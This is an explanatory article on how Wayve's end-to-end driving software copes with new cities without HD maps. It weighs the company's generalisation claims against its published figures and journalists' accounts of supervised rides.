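# Alex Kendall on generalisation: Wayve's self-driving cars in new cities without detailed maps

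## What it means to drive without a detailed map

Wayve is a London company that develops self-driving software for carmakers to build into their vehicles. Chief executive Alex Kendall co-founded it in 2017, the year he completed a doctorate in deep learning at the University of Cambridge, according to Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026). Nissan plans to put the software in a van in Japan, and Mercedes-Benz signed a deal in September 2026 to use it in cars within two years, as Lambert reported in *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars* (2026).

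Kendall gives two reasons why software that drives without a detailed map needs to generalise. Generalisation makes the car safe, because every drive brings something that was not in the training data. It also lets one system spread to many cities, because engineers do not have to prepare each place in advance. "Autonomous driving is all about generalization," he said in *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, a podcast episode from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital.

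In machine learning, generalisation usually means performing well in situations that were not in the training data. Kendall defines it more strictly, as being able to reason about or understand something never seen before. His example came from a drive that same day, when a road worker was rolling out a carpet-like object at a pedestrian crossing but did not want to step out, and the car had to decide whether to pass without yielding. A car may generalise in the usual sense without much reasoning, simply because a new street resembles many others in its training data.

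Wayve's most visible commitment to the idea is that its cars drive without high-definition (HD) maps, on which several competitors rely.

### What an HD map supplies

An HD map is a detailed, pre-built 3D record of a road network. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, sells driverless rides in about a dozen cities. Its *Building maps for a self-driving car* (2016) lists details that an HD map has and an ordinary map lacks, including kerb heights, junction widths and the exact locations of traffic lights. Waymo (2020) explained that to map a new place, staff first manually drive sensor-equipped cars down each street while lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, records the surroundings in 3D. The company then processes the recording into a map with lane lines, signals and speed limits, and tests it before sending it to the fleet.

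The map's first use is to locate the car. The car scans its surroundings and searches the map for the place that matches the scan, using GPS only to narrow the search. Robohub described a Google version of such a map that stored the texture of the road surface, down to individual cracks and repairs.

Once the car has located itself, the map also shows what lies ahead, including things the sensors cannot detect yet. Waymo's map records where side-road traffic faces a stop sign, so as its car nears a junction, the software can notice early if another car is coming too fast to stop. The map also includes local laws, such as those for San Francisco's "Safety Zones", where a driver may not pass a stopped bus at more than 10 mph. Storing the position of every traffic light can help software reject a light detected where none should be. Axios' *Self-driving cars would be nowhere without HD maps*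 (2021) describes a clip posted that year by a Tesla owner, in which Autopilot mistook a low moon for a yellow traffic light and kept telling the car to slow down.

A car without an HD map has to use its sensors to work out where the lanes run, which one it is in, which light governs that lane and who has priority as it drives. Kendall told Autocar's *A ride in UK's first autonomous taxi* that a Wayve car can drive through any traffic light in the UK, Europe, Asia or North America. The disadvantage is that the car has only what its sensors pick up at that moment. If a parked lorry hides a stop line, a car with an HD map still has the line's position stored. *A Benchmark for Vision-Centric HD Mapping by V2I Systems* (2025) concerns cars that build their own detailed map as they drive. It lists the limits of on-vehicle sensors and road conditions as drawbacks compared with maps made beforehand.

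Wayve's cars drive without a detailed map, but they still follow a route like one from a phone's sat-nav. The route can specify a left turn at the next junction, but not the junction's shape or where to stop. Kendall says on the podcast that safety-critical behaviour and smoothness carry over almost uniformly from country to country, and that the harder part is what he calls utility, which covers navigation, road signs and the meaning of the road layout. An HD map would store much of this information.

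### From sensors to a driving path

Wayve calls the older design AV1.0 and its own AV2.0. *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle* (Hawke, E and colleagues, 2021), which Kendall co-wrote, sets out these labels. AV1.0 is a chain of modules. One locates the car on its map, another detects and labels the objects around the car, a third predicts how they will move, a fourth plans what the car should do, and the last turns the plan into steering and braking. Engineers hand-write rules for much of the planning and design the summaries that each module passes to the next.

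Wayve sees the weakness in those summaries. A system that sorts the world into a fixed list of categories may misinterpret a pedestrian walking a bicycle, an example from the position paper. The planner then works from the wrong description. Errors can also build up along the chain. *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023), a thesis that describes Wayve's approach, attributes this to modules that do not pass on the uncertainty in their outputs.

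AV2.0 replaces most of the chain with an end-to-end model, one neural network trained on driving data:

1. Sensor data enters the network together with the route. Some of Wayve's cars use only cameras, and others add radar and lidar.
2. The network turns this input into a path for the car to follow over the next moments. No engineer specifies in advance what a cyclist is or what to do about one.
3. Control software steers, accelerates and brakes to keep the car on the path.

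The third step shows that the term "end-to-end" is a little loose. Hawke and his co-authors wrote in 2021 that they did not think connecting a network directly to the steering and pedals would solve driving, and that classical control methods still worked very well for following a path. Kendall accepted "sensor inputs, motion output" as a description of Wayve only "at a very simple level", because the system also has to support a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that it is safe enough for its use. According to Claims Journal, Wayve's system produces a "safety map" of the traffic around it and identifies safe paths. Unlike an HD map, this safety map is a live picture of the scene.

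Wayve trains a large base model, which it calls a foundation model, on data from many countries, vehicles and sensor layouts. It then specialises that model for the sensors and computer chip of a particular car, rather than training a separate network from scratch for each customer. Kendall says more than 99 per cent of the cost, time and effort goes into the base model. The second of his two claims depends heavily on this company figure, because if the share were much lower, each new vehicle would be a separate project.

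Kendall also says that Wayve deliberately trains its models to reason, using world models, which are networks that simulate what could happen next on the road. He credits world models with behaviour such as creeping forward at a turn with a blocked view until the car can see. He may be right, but human drivers do this too, and a network that only copied them could learn to do it.

Kendall concedes that the contrast with AV1.0 is now less sharp than the labels suggest. He called the basic distinction "maybe unfair", because anyone competent now uses deep learning in various parts of the system. In his view, what remains of the older design is the hand-built interfaces between components, the HD maps and perhaps a reliance on a lot of hardware. Waymo now uses end-to-end AI alongside maps and hand-written code, which it considers necessary for safety. Wayve's position has changed too. Around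 the time of a funding round in January 2022, Kendall listed lidar, HD maps and rules among the "prohibitive hurdles to scale", in a post quoted in the University of Cambridge's *Alumni stories*. He still objects to HD maps, but he now describes cameras and radar all round plus a lidar at the front, for under $2,000, as a great platform for self-driving cars.

### A junction after roadworks

Suppose a company mapped a junction in spring. In summer, a contractor digs up the nearside lane, paints temporary lines that shift traffic sideways, leaves the old lines half visible and puts a portable traffic light at the new stop line. Changes like this are common. *CleanMAP* (2025) describes map updates that mainly involved shifted lane lines, with outdated markings to remove and new ones to add.

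The map-based car has to find its position even though some of the features it matches against are gone. It then has to detect that the road differs from the map, rely on its sensors rather than the map, and either drive through using the sensor data or take another route. Waymo wrote in 2020 that its cars detect changes by comparing live sensor data with the stored map, and can then reroute and alert the rest of the fleet in real time. Missing a change is dangerous because the car then plans a path along a lane that is now a trench. A false alarm is less serious, causing a needless stop or detour. *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes reliably detecting every local change as an open problem.

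At roadworks, a car without a detailed map has no old layout to discard, but it still has to choose between the old and new lane markings, recognise that the temporary traffic light applies to its lane, and find the exit on its sat-nav route, which the contractor may have closed. It can fail by following the old markings or missing the light. It also has no map that could reveal a misreading of the road, so either the system has to detect its own uncertainty or a person has to step in. The next car doesn't benefit from a corrected map either.

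When a road's lanes change, a car with a detailed map and a car without one both have to read the new layout from their sensors. The map helps when the road hasn't changed. Kendall is betting that a car that can handle unfamiliar layouts well enough doesn't need a map for unchanged roads either.

### Who is responsible for the driving

Most of Wayve's public driving has been supervised, meaning the software drives while a person in the driver's seat watches and can take over. Each takeover is called an intervention. Counting interventions is a natural but imperfect way to score a drive, because a cautious supervisor will take over sooner than a relaxed one.

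The car industry grades automation by how much the human must still do. Level 2+ is an informal name for advanced driver assistance. The car may steer itself through a city with the driver's hands off the wheel, but the driver must monitor it at all times. At Level 3, the driver can look away under certain conditions but must take over when alerted. Level 4 needs no human within set conditions, such as a particular area or type of weather. Wayve intends its software to cover the whole range, from "eyes on, hands off" to "no driver", in the words of a company presentation by Fabris (2025), in *Driving Change*.

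Level 2+ and Level 4 differ in what happens when the software makes a mistake and whether anyone is there to correct it, so a video of a car crossing a city smoothly does not show its level. For example, headlines called the cars in the service that Wayve (2026) launched with Uber in London in September 2026 robotaxis, but a trained and licensed driver supervises every trip. Popa (2026) explained in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that the law requires a driver because the cars operate as private hire vehicles, and that the service did not use the permit route for driverless taxis that Britain had opened in May. Wayve's driving was also supervised in the first 90 cities of its 2025 tour, which eventually covered more than 500.

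### Where the idea came from

The approach goes back to a demonstration in Cambridge in February 2019, when Wayve had a small Renault Twizy drive itself through city streets using cameras and a sat-nav route, without an HD map. Wayve's *Learned urban driving* (2019) presented the system as the first end-to-end one to control both steering and speed along a route chosen by the user. *Urban Driving with Conditional Imitation Learning* (Hawke, Shen and colleagues, 2019) gives the details.

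The method was to copy human drivers. The team recorded about 30 hours of driving over six months and adjusted the network's parameters θ to minimise

Σᵢ L(π_θ(oᵢ, cᵢ), aᵢ)

where oᵢ is what the cameras recorded at moment i, cᵢ is the route command (left, right or straight on), aᵢ is what the human driver did, π_θ is the network's output and L measures the gap between the two. The command is needed because a camera image of a junction cannot settle which way the passenger wants to go.

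The team then tested the car on two routes of about 1 km each, in the city where it had collected the training data. Neither route was in that data, although some sections overlapped with it. The three main versions of the network needed an intervention every 222 to 306 metres, and more often when following another car. The paper gives roadworks as an example of the obstacles that the safety driver had to keep the car from hitting. New Atlas' *After just 20 hours of training* noted that the car in Wayve's video never exceeded 11 mph and called it "slow, wobbly and untrustworthy", but admired how little training it had received.

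The single-camera network drove 222 metres between interventions when trained on all the data, and 44 metres when trained on a quarter of it. Wayve took this as a sign that more varied data would improve driving, though the 44-metre figure rests on two attempts. A version trained from scratch on driving data alone managed 30 metres. The better versions had first learned to label objects and estimate distances from other image collections. Part of the old perception module therefore remained in the network, which does not fit the slogan well.

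The 2021 position paper developed a programme from this experience. Hawke and colleagues argued that the main obstacle to self-driving was "technical scalability", rather than regulation or cost. By this they meant the ability of the decision-making software to generalise to new situations quickly and well enough for deployment. They objected to HD maps because upkeep becomes complex as the world changes, and because a car with sufficiently robust decision-making might not need them. They also allowed for other safeguards, including simpler systems that would stop the car when the network had no clear decision.

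The paper contained no new driving results and listed generalisation as one of seven unsolved "grand challenges". It predicted that a learned system could move to a new place relatively easily if what it had learned was general enough, and added that "no classical AV stack can do this". Driving on two routes in one city could not test that prediction.

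## What counted as a new city in each demonstration

Wayve first tested that prediction at some scale in September 2021, when it took its cars to five British cities outside London. It moved on to the US in 2024 and to Germany and Japan in 2025, and its 2025 tour covered more than 500 cities. The company describes many of these places as new or unseen. A city can be new to a driving model in several ways, though, and some are much harder than others:

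- New to the test fleet: Wayve's software has never driven there, but the training data may include recordings from the city.
- Sparse data: the only recordings come from Wayve's partners, such as carmakers and other companies' fleets, and there are few of them.
- No data: the training data contains nothing from the city, though it may contain plenty from the next town.
- New country: the signs, road markings and traffic laws differ from those in the training data, and sometimes the side of the road does too.

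A model trained in London has data on British traffic lights, bus lanes and zebra crossings, even if it has none from Leeds. In the US, the same model would have to handle four-way stops for the first time and drive on the other side of the road.

Wayve usually describes driving in a new city as "zero-shot", a term from machine learning. In a funding announcement, Wayve (2026) defined it as performing a task in a new domain without retraining or fine-tuning on data from that domain. The company treats each city as a domain. It called its driving zero-shot in every city on the 2025 tour because it had not fine-tuned the model for any of them beforehand, although the general training data included recordings from more than half of them. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* uses the term more strictly for Wayve's first drives in the US, which the model made without any training on roads where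 traffic keeps right.

### Five British cities

The 2021 test took a model trained in London to Cambridge, Coventry, Leeds, Liverpool and Manchester, all in the UK. These cities were new in that the model had no data from them, and Wayve did not adapt it to any of them. The cars drove more than 610 km over three weeks. Clarkson (2021) described the test in *Wayve tests autonomous cars in new cities*, written for the Virgin Group, which had invested in Wayve.

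Wayve chose cities and routes that differed in layout, traffic density and difficulty. The Manchester areas had more pedestrians, bus lanes and traffic lights, and the Leeds routes had almost four times as many cycle lanes. London has all of these features in different proportions, and its signs and traffic laws are the same.

Cambridge is an odd choice for a list of unseen cities, because Wayve recorded the training data for its 2019 experiment there. The city could still be new to the 2021 model if Wayve left those recordings out of its training data, but the company's engineers had worked on Cambridge's streets for years.

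Clarkson calls the results promising but does not give the number of interventions or say how the same model performed in London. A supervised car can cover 610 km however often it needs help. At the rates from the 2019 Cambridge experiment, one intervention every 222 to 306 metres, the distance would have taken roughly 2,000 to 2,700 interventions, though the 2021 model was presumably much better. The published distance therefore shows only that a London model could drive in other British cities under supervision, not how much worse it drove there.

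### The United States and Germany

*Wayve's latest data makes the case for generalizable AI driving* (James, 2025) reports that Wayve expanded to the US in late October 2024 and published results the following March. The US test was much harder than the British one because the country, its rules and driving on the right were all new to the model.

The first drives went worse than in Britain. EV Magazine reports that performance improved fivefold after the model trained on 100 hours of US data, and 40-fold after a further 400 hours. Wayve collected the 500 hours over eight weeks. That is a small amount of data for a new country, about what one person driving full-time would record in three months. The company's press release, reprinted in Automotive World as *Wayve demonstrates generalizable AI driving in the US*, describes the result as "approaching UK-equivalent performance". Kendall later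 told Sequoia Capital that hundreds of hours of data had brought the system within 10 per cent of its best performance.

The published accounts do not define "performance", but they allow a rough estimate of how far it fell in the US. If the 40-fold gain is measured from the first US drives and brought the model close to its British level, then performance on those first drives was about a fortieth of that level. For example, if performance meant distance between interventions and the British figure was 40 km, the first US figure would have been about 1 km. On this reading, the model generalised poorly to a new country at first and then learned quickly.

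Much of what the model had to learn was specific to American roads, including four-way stops, right turns at red lights, left turns across oncoming traffic and merging onto freeways from short slip roads. Wayve also tested these skills off the road, where pass rates rose significantly as the training data grew from 10 to 500 hours, with notable gains by 100 hours, according to EV Magazine. When Wayve moved the model to a new type of car, training it on 100 hours of data from that car improved performance eightfold.

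Wayve next tested the model in Germany. Without any fine-tuning on German data, the model performed three times better on its first drives there than on its first drives in the US. Wayve attributes this to more varied training data, which it says helps a model generalise to each new market.

The comparison can't establish this, because the model had already switched to driving on the right when it moved from Britain to the US, and didn't have to change sides again for Germany. Kendall mentions this on the podcast as one reason each new market needs less data than the last. The change of side could account for the whole threefold difference. *Wayve* (2026), an online compilation of the company's published results, suggests that Germany may also resemble Britain more than the US does. Wayve also updates its models every month, so the one that reached Germany was probably better in general.

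A result three times as good as a poor one can still be poor. By the same rough arithmetic as before, the first German drives performed at about a thirteenth of the British level. EV Magazine says that Wayve then refined the model with German data, partly to prepare it for the Autobahn and for snow.

Wayve's chart of training loss, a measure of a model's errors on recorded data, is somewhat better evidence for the value of variety. Models trained on a mix of British and American data had lower loss in every region, including Germany, where none of the data was recorded. This comparison doesn't depend on how hard the first routes in each country were. But the American data added both variety and driving on the right, so the chart can't show which of them helped. Wayve could separate the two by adding the same amount of data from another country that drives on the left, such as Ireland, and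 checking whether performance in Germany improved as much.

### Japan

Wayve published its Japanese results on 22 October 2025, according to MarkLines' *Wayve, UK, announces adoption of Embodied AI for Japan's complex driving environments*. UKTN's *Wayve brings embodied AI driving to Japan* (2025) reported that the software completed its first drives on its first day in the country, without maps or re-engineering. A Wayve event page gives the timing as "within days".

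Performance doubled within a month, and EVMagz reports that only 1 per cent of the data was collected locally. Within three months, Wayve had a global model that included 2 per cent Japanese data and performed consistently in all its test markets.

Japan drives on the left, as Britain does, so the model did not have to switch sides of the road as it had in the US. But it had to handle Japanese writing on signs, unfamiliar road layouts and different driving habits. Kendall told Sequoia Capital that the vehicle was new as well. Wayve first drove in Tokyo, and first got the Nissan it would use there, four months before it gave journalists rides in September 2025.

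The amount of data Wayve needed cannot be worked out from the small percentages alone. If the full training set held 50,000 hours, 1 per cent would be 500 hours, which is all that Wayve used to adapt to the US. Kendall says that each new market takes "exponentially less data". Checking this would require the hours for Japan and Germany as well, and the same performance target in each country.

The performance measure is also unclear. UKTN calls it "the company's internal metric", and none of the reports explains what goes into it. It could be the distance between interventions, a pass rate on test scenarios or a weighted score.

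EVMagz lists gains of up to 275 per cent in Japan, 210 per cent in the US, 190 per cent in Germany and 150 per cent in Britain after Wayve had optimised the system. Taken literally, performance rose to 3.75 times its starting level in Japan and 2.5 times in Britain. Japanese recordings probably did little for driving in Britain, so most of the British gain must have come from general improvements to the model. If those improvements helped equally in Japan, Japanese data would account for only the remaining factor of 1.5. This is a crude calculation from "up to" figures, but it suggests that much of the progress in Japan would have happened without Japanese data.

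### The 500-city tour

The US, German and Japanese tests each involved a few places in a new country. In 2025, Wayve set out to take one model to 500 cities without retraining it, on a tour it called the AI-500 Roadshow. Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) describes the first 90 cities, in Europe, North America and Japan, which the cars visited in 90 days. By then, the cars had driven for over 10,000 hours under supervision, half of that time in dense urban areas.

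Of the 90 cities, 62 per cent, or about 56, were new to the test fleet. Wayve had only sparse partner data for 47 per cent (about 42) and no data for 14 per cent (about 13). These two shares add up to 61 per cent, so they are probably a breakdown of the cities that were new to the fleet. In that case, Wayve's software had already driven in the other 34 or so, and those cities were not new in any useful sense. "Sight unseen" strictly describes only the 13 or so cities without data.

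A city with no training data can still be close to places where data was collected. Fabris gives two examples of cities without data, Varese in northern Italy and Minato in Japan. Minato is a self-governing ward of central Tokyo and borders Chiyoda, another ward on the tour. Tokyo was also one of four areas where Wayve's own fleets had collected training data, along with London, Stuttgart and the San Francisco Bay Area. The model may have had no recordings from Minato but many from a few streets away. Varese is a more convincing example because it is hundreds of kilometres from the nearest of those four areas.

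For the whole tour, the *Wayve* compilation gives 506 cities, 46,347 hours and 1.45 million km. The company's funding announcement breaks the cities down by how much local driving data it had before testing. It lists 219 cities with none, 260 with fewer than 10 km and "a further 81" with less than 100 km. These numbers add up to 560, which is more than the number of cities on the tour, so the 260 must overlap with the 219 and presumably include all of them. The compilation supports this reading. It says that 67 per cent of the cities had less than 100 km of data, and 260 plus 81 is 67 per cent of 506. The breakdown is then as follows:

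| Local driving data before testing | Cities | Share of 506 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 219 | 43% |
| Some, but under 10 km | 41 | 8% |
| 10 km to under 100 km | 81 | 16% |
| 100 km or more | 165 | 33% |

The share of cities without data was 43 per cent over the whole tour, compared with 14 per cent in the first 90. If the 506 include those 90, about half of the cities that Wayve added later had no data. 100 km is only a few hours of city driving, so the model can't have relied much on local recordings in two-thirds of the cities. This is good evidence for one part of Kendall's case, that engineers do not have to prepare each city before a supervised car can drive there.

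The tour was a weaker test of new countries. Wayve says it trained the foundation model on data from over 70 countries, so the model had probably seen roads in most or all of the countries it visited. According to the *Wayve* compilation, the model was also given the country and the side of the road as inputs, so it did not have to work out from the street alone which national rules applied. This is sensible, as a human driver also knows which country they are in.

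Wayve's published totals do not include an intervention rate for the tour. Comparing the rate in the 219 cities without data with the rate in the 165 with at least 100 km would be especially useful. Similar rates would suggest that local data matters little, while a much higher rate in the cities without data would mean that the count of 506 includes many cities where the cars drove much less well.

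It is also unclear whether one unchanged model drove in all 506 cities. In June 2025, Wayve wrote "One AI model. 90 cities. Zero retraining", and the funding announcement describes "a single global AI Driver model" for the full tour. The compilation says there was one set of weights, the numbers a network learns in training. But Kendall told Sequoia Capital that Wayve updates its large models "month on month", and the company built a new global model with Japanese data the same year. In its June report, Wayve also described the remaining routes as "opportunities to advance our model".

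Wayve may have frozen one version for the tour while it developed others, or it may have meant that one model at a time served every city, with newer versions replacing older ones. The cars drove almost 2,900 km per city on average, nearly five times the distance of the entire 2021 test. If Wayve trained later versions on those drives, a city was no longer new after the first visit, and neighbouring cities would have become more familiar too. The tour would then show that Wayve could keep expanding without tuning its software for each city. That is commercially useful, but a frozen model would be a cleaner test of generalisation.

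### What carried over between countries

Kendall bases his claim that safety and smoothness, which he calls flow, carry over better than utility on Wayve's own measurements. He said the figures for safety and flow were "almost uniform" across the countries where the company operates. Utility varied more because the cars encountered signs in new languages, different rules and different driving cultures.

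This is plausible because braking for a pedestrian takes much the same skill in Tokyo as in London, and passengers everywhere dislike jerky steering. But the meaning of a sign has to be learned country by country.

Kendall's remark is harder to reconcile with the 40-fold improvement in the US. If safety and flow were uniform from the first day, nearly all of the initial shortfall must have been in utility. Alternatively, he may have been describing performance after Wayve had adapted the model to each country, in which case uniform figures are weaker evidence of generalisation. His remark could mean either, and Wayve's published figures do not separate safety, flow and utility.

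The safety and utility categories also overlap. Kendall says the model learned to turn right at red lights in the US and then had to learn that it couldn't do so in Germany. He treats this as a matter of utility, but a car that turns on red in Stuttgart could hit someone crossing on a green signal. The safety score for a new country therefore depends partly on how Wayve classifies breaking a local traffic rule by mistake.

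Cities in the same country share most of their signs and traffic laws, so adding cities in countries already covered by the model's training data mainly tests safety and flow, which Kendall says transfer well. Driving in a country for the first time is the hardest test of utility, and Wayve has published before-and-after figures for only a few new countries.

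## What outside observers saw

Wayve has not published an intervention rate for its 2025 tour, so the best outside evidence of how its cars drive comes from people who have ridden in them. About a dozen, most of them journalists, have described their rides. Nearly all praised the driving, and only one mentioned a takeover. But most rode as guests of Wayve or Nissan, in places where Wayve was already testing.

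### An engineer's drive around Leonberg

The most technical account is *Wayve's Embodied AI in Leonberg* (2025), which Juergen Dickmann wrote for DVN, a trade newsletter. Dickmann is an engineer who has worked on driver assistance and radar for more than 20 years. Wayve's vice-president of hardware invited him for a drive on a Monday morning in December 2025 around Leonberg, a town near Stuttgart where Wayve has a test centre.

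The car was a Ford Mustang Mach-E with cameras all round and a radar at the front, but no lidar. It drove on the A8 motorway, on rural roads between villages and through old town centres, with speed limits from 30 to 120 km/h. The drive began before sunrise, in temperatures just below freezing, with patches of ice on the ground.

Dickmann singles out a 90-degree left turn in an old-town street. Parked vehicles left barely more than one lane, and a delivery van was coming the other way. The car slowed well in advance, kept to the right to leave room, and turned without clipping the kerb or making the van brake hard. This requires accurately judging the car's size and the remaining gap while both vehicles move. Dickmann adds that such streets often expose weaknesses in systems trained mainly on wide American roads. Wayve's model could have learned the skill from recordings made around Stuttgart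 or from British data, since narrow streets are also common in Britain.

At a zebra crossing, a family was stepping out from the right and another vehicle was ahead of the Wayve car. Dickmann credits the system with anticipating the need to yield before the crossing came fully into view. But he also says the car matched the deceleration of the vehicle in front, and a car merely following that vehicle would have slowed in the same way. His better example of anticipation is a residential area with children on bicycles, where the car drove at a speed that suited the visibility rather than at the limit.

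Dickmann arrived sceptical and left with "cautious optimism". He thinks the system handles complex city driving about as maturely as those of better-funded competitors. But he did not see it drive in heavy rain, snow or low sun, which he calls critical conditions for a system that relies mainly on cameras. He also found the radar sparse, though he has long championed high-resolution radar, as he acknowledges.

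He expects the hardest questions for end-to-end systems to be about safety cases and European approval, but the visit left too little time to discuss how to build a safety case for an opaque model. Christian Senger, who runs Volkswagen's self-driving business and so competes with Wayve, told Autocar that "Regulators in Europe will not accept end-to-end AI."

Dickmann, who rode in the passenger seat, writes that he mentally prepared to intervene several times, and that each time the car slowed early and kept its place in the lane. He does not give the length of the drive or the number of interventions.

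### London

Robert Hart, in *I rode in one of the UK's first self-driving cars*, describes a ride around north London for The Verge in late 2025. The car coped with roadworks, buses, learner drivers and groups of cyclists, and the safety driver never took over. When a blind man with a cane edged out between two parked cars, the car slowed and changed course before Hart could react. Wayve told him it had not staged the scene. Hart found the car more hesitant than the Waymo he had taken in San Francisco. The Wayve car stayed behind a cyclist he thought any Londoner would have overtaken.

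Autocar's reporter rode through north London for nearly an hour, and the safety driver did not touch the wheel or pedals. About 40 minutes in, the car had to turn right into a busy street while a parked taxi blocked the view to the left. It crept forward until there was a gap, then joined the traffic. Kelvin Chan (2026) reports in *Self-driving taxis hit London* that a car took the Associated Press round a three-mile loop in north London without any problems. The only rough moment was when a traffic light changed as the car approached and it braked firmly enough to jolt the passengers.

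Two more rides took place in September 2026, the week Wayve and Uber launched their London service. A New York Times article, republished by The Irish Times, describes a car passing Westminster Abbey and the Houses of Parliament while the driver's hands rested on his lap, even at pedestrian crossings and roadworks. Kendall gave the paper an interview from the back seat. Olivia Solon of Bloomberg rode on a wet morning that week and, according to Popa, described the driver's hands still hovering over the steering wheel. The difference may reflect the drivers' habits or the weather more than the software.

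The least favourable account from London comes from Phil Farrelly, a black-cab driver. He told The New York Times that two weeks earlier he had driven into a traffic jam near Tower Bridge, where two autonomous vehicles had met face to face on a one-lane road and neither could get out until the safety drivers took over. The newspaper did not name the companies, and Waymo was also testing in London, so the cars may not have been Wayve's. But any cautious system could plausibly have this problem. Two automated cars may each wait for the other, whereas the van in Leonberg had a human driver who could adapt to Wayve's car.

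### Tokyo

Nissan first demonstrated prototypes with Wayve's software in central Tokyo in September 2025. Nissan (2025) said that the cars, based on its electric Ariya, used lidar. Associated Press' *Nissan Enters Self-Driving Vehicle Race* also lists 11 cameras and five radars, far more sensors than the car in Leonberg had. It describes the car braking for red lights, pedestrians and other vehicles at junctions. Reuters' *Nissan showcases assisted driving system using UK startup Wayve's technology* (2025) covered the same demonstrations, but neither agency gave the length of the route or said whether the supervisor took over.

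Journalists published fuller accounts after press drives in April 2026. Five accounts describe 40-minute rides with a Nissan engineer in the driver's seat, and none mentions a takeover. What Car?'s *Tackling Tokyo in a self-driving car* gives the distance as five miles, an average of 7.5 mph.

The Drive's *Nissan Says Its Next-Gen ProPilot Is As Good as a Human Driver* describes roadworks that had closed one side of a street. A worker stopped the car with a lit wand. It waited until she waved it on, then drove through while a cement truck reversed beside it. Edmunds' *An AI-Powered Nissan Ariya Drove Me Around Tokyo* reports that the car braked hard when a pedestrian ran onto a crossing, then edged forward before the person was fully across. The writer approved because a human driver would have done the same, though a stricter judge might have wanted the car to wait.

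The accounts disagree about whether the route was chosen in advance. Nissan told Jeff Perez, in *I Tried Nissan's Hands-Free Driving Tech in Tokyo*, that it was not, while Edmunds says that the engineer entered a preselected one. Edmunds and What Car? both describe driving under the Shimbashi overpass, and three of the writers describe narrow streets where pedestrians stepped out, so Nissan probably took its guests through many of the same streets. If so, its engineers could have practised there, even if the system had no detailed map of those streets.

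Of the five writers, only What Car? and Ginny Buckley (2026), in *Nissan's self-driving car took me on a drive around Tokyo*, credit Wayve with the software. Perez calls the software undisclosed, and The Drive calls it Nissan's own. What Car? and Buckley are probably right, since Nissan had already announced that its prototypes used Wayve's software. The Drive discloses that Nissan paid for its writer's travel and accommodation.

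Buckley found the ride more fluid than any she had taken in a Waymo or with Tesla's system, but the car was much more polite than she would have been when turning right at a busy crossing. What Car? also wanted it to be more assertive at times. Tetsuya Iijima, who leads the project at Nissan, told Buckley that the system learns from data chosen to make it behave like "a good, careful driver". That could also explain why Wayve's software seemed so patient to Hart in London.

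This kind of caution helps a car finish a press ride without an intervention. When the car waits because it is uncertain, its supervisor has little reason to take over, and the ride takes only a few seconds longer. A passenger can't easily tell whether the car interpreted the scene correctly or waited because it couldn't.

### Detroit

The only takeover happened in downtown Detroit, around September 2025. Tech Brew's *UK-based self-driving startup Wayve takes its tech on the road* describes a 20-minute ride on a preplanned route, in a car with six cameras and a front radar. Before a right turn, the car waited for a cyclist to cross. Later it stopped at a junction near roadworks, where a worker across the street was gesturing to show it how to proceed. The safety operator gestured back, took the controls and drove on.

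Detroit is also the most likely of these places to have been new to the system. The car was there for a road show, far from the four areas where Wayve's own fleets had collected training data. But Tech Brew does not say whether the company had driven the route before or had recordings from Detroit, which partners could have supplied, since the city is the centre of the American car industry.

One takeover in Detroit is not enough to conclude that the unfamiliar city was the cause. The car in Tokyo obeyed a road worker on familiar ground, but it had lidar and almost twice as many cameras, and its software was probably about half a year newer. It was also responding to a lit wand, which is easier to read than a wave from across a junction. The Detroit operator may also have stepped in before the car could work out what to do.

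Wayve's staff told Hart that they had recently driven in the Scottish Highlands and returned unharmed. Hart was not on that drive, which might have been a better test.

### Short rides on familiar ground

The rides add up to very little driving, and almost all of it took place near Wayve's or Nissan's test sites:

| Rider | Place and date | Length | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Brew | Detroit, around September 2025 | 20 minutes | One, at roadworks |
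| Hart | North London, late 2025 | Not given | None |
| Autocar | North London, late 2025 | Nearly an hour | None |
| Dickmann | Leonberg, December 2025 | Not given | None mentioned |
| Chan, for the Associated Press | North London, early 2026 | 3 miles | None mentioned |
| Five journalists | Tokyo, April 2026 | 40 minutes each | None mentioned |
| The New York Times | Central London, September 2026 | Not given | None mentioned |
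| Solon | London, September 2026 | Not given | Not known |

A short ride without a takeover is weak evidence of how often a car needs help. Suppose one car needs help every 20 miles on average, and another every 500 miles. If takeovers come at random, the first car has about a 78 per cent chance (e^(−5/20)) of completing a five-mile drive without one, and the second has about a 99 per cent chance, so a passenger would usually see no difference. Even if the five journalists in Tokyo rode separately and covered five miles each, the first car would have a 29 per cent chance of completing all 25 miles without help.

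The riders saw things that a distance or a count of cities leaves out, such as how the car creeps forward when its view is blocked or makes room for a van. Their accounts are useful evidence of how well the car drives, but much weaker evidence of generalisation, because a car in north London or Leonberg may have learned from recordings of the same streets. A ride to an address that a reporter picked at random in one of the 219 tour cities without training data would have been a much harder test.

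### Measurements from outside the company

Independent researchers have commented on Wayve's plans, but their published remarks include no tests of the cars. In the University of Warwick's *WMG Professor welcomes Wayve-Uber announcement on autonomous rides* (2026), the safety researcher Siddartha Khastgir welcomed the London launch but repeated his view that "no one should simply arrive in London and deploy autonomous technology". His remark was about deployment rather than supervised testing, so a successful first day in a new city would not be enough to satisfy him. Kevin Vincent, who directs a research centre for automated cars at Coventry University, told the Associated Press that robotaxis would be best at filling gaps in public transport, such as in villages that have lost their buses. Of the riders, only Dickmann describes driving on country roads between villages.

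Companies that test self-driving cars in California under a permit must report every year how often a safety driver took over because of a technical failure or another concern. The state calls each takeover a disengagement. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, used these reports to show that the self-driving company Nuro averaged 646 miles per disengagement in 2025, down from 2,044 the year before. A journalist on a press ride would be unlikely to notice a decline like that.

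No such figure exists for Wayve. California's motor vehicle department did not list the company among its permit holders in March 2025 (California DMV, 2025) or October 2026 (California DMV, 2026). Wayve has tested in San Francisco, but *Wayve begins testing self-driving technology in San Francisco, US* (Sailo, 2024) reported that the programme focused on driver assistance. The reports exclude systems below Level 3 and all testing outside the state, according to *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (California DMV, 2026).

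A company can therefore keep a capable system out of the disengagement data by testing it as driver assistance. Iijima described Nissan's prototype to Buckley as "Level 4 capable, but a Level 2 system". Nissan holds a Californian permit, but its disengagement figures would measure Wayve's software only if they covered cars running it.

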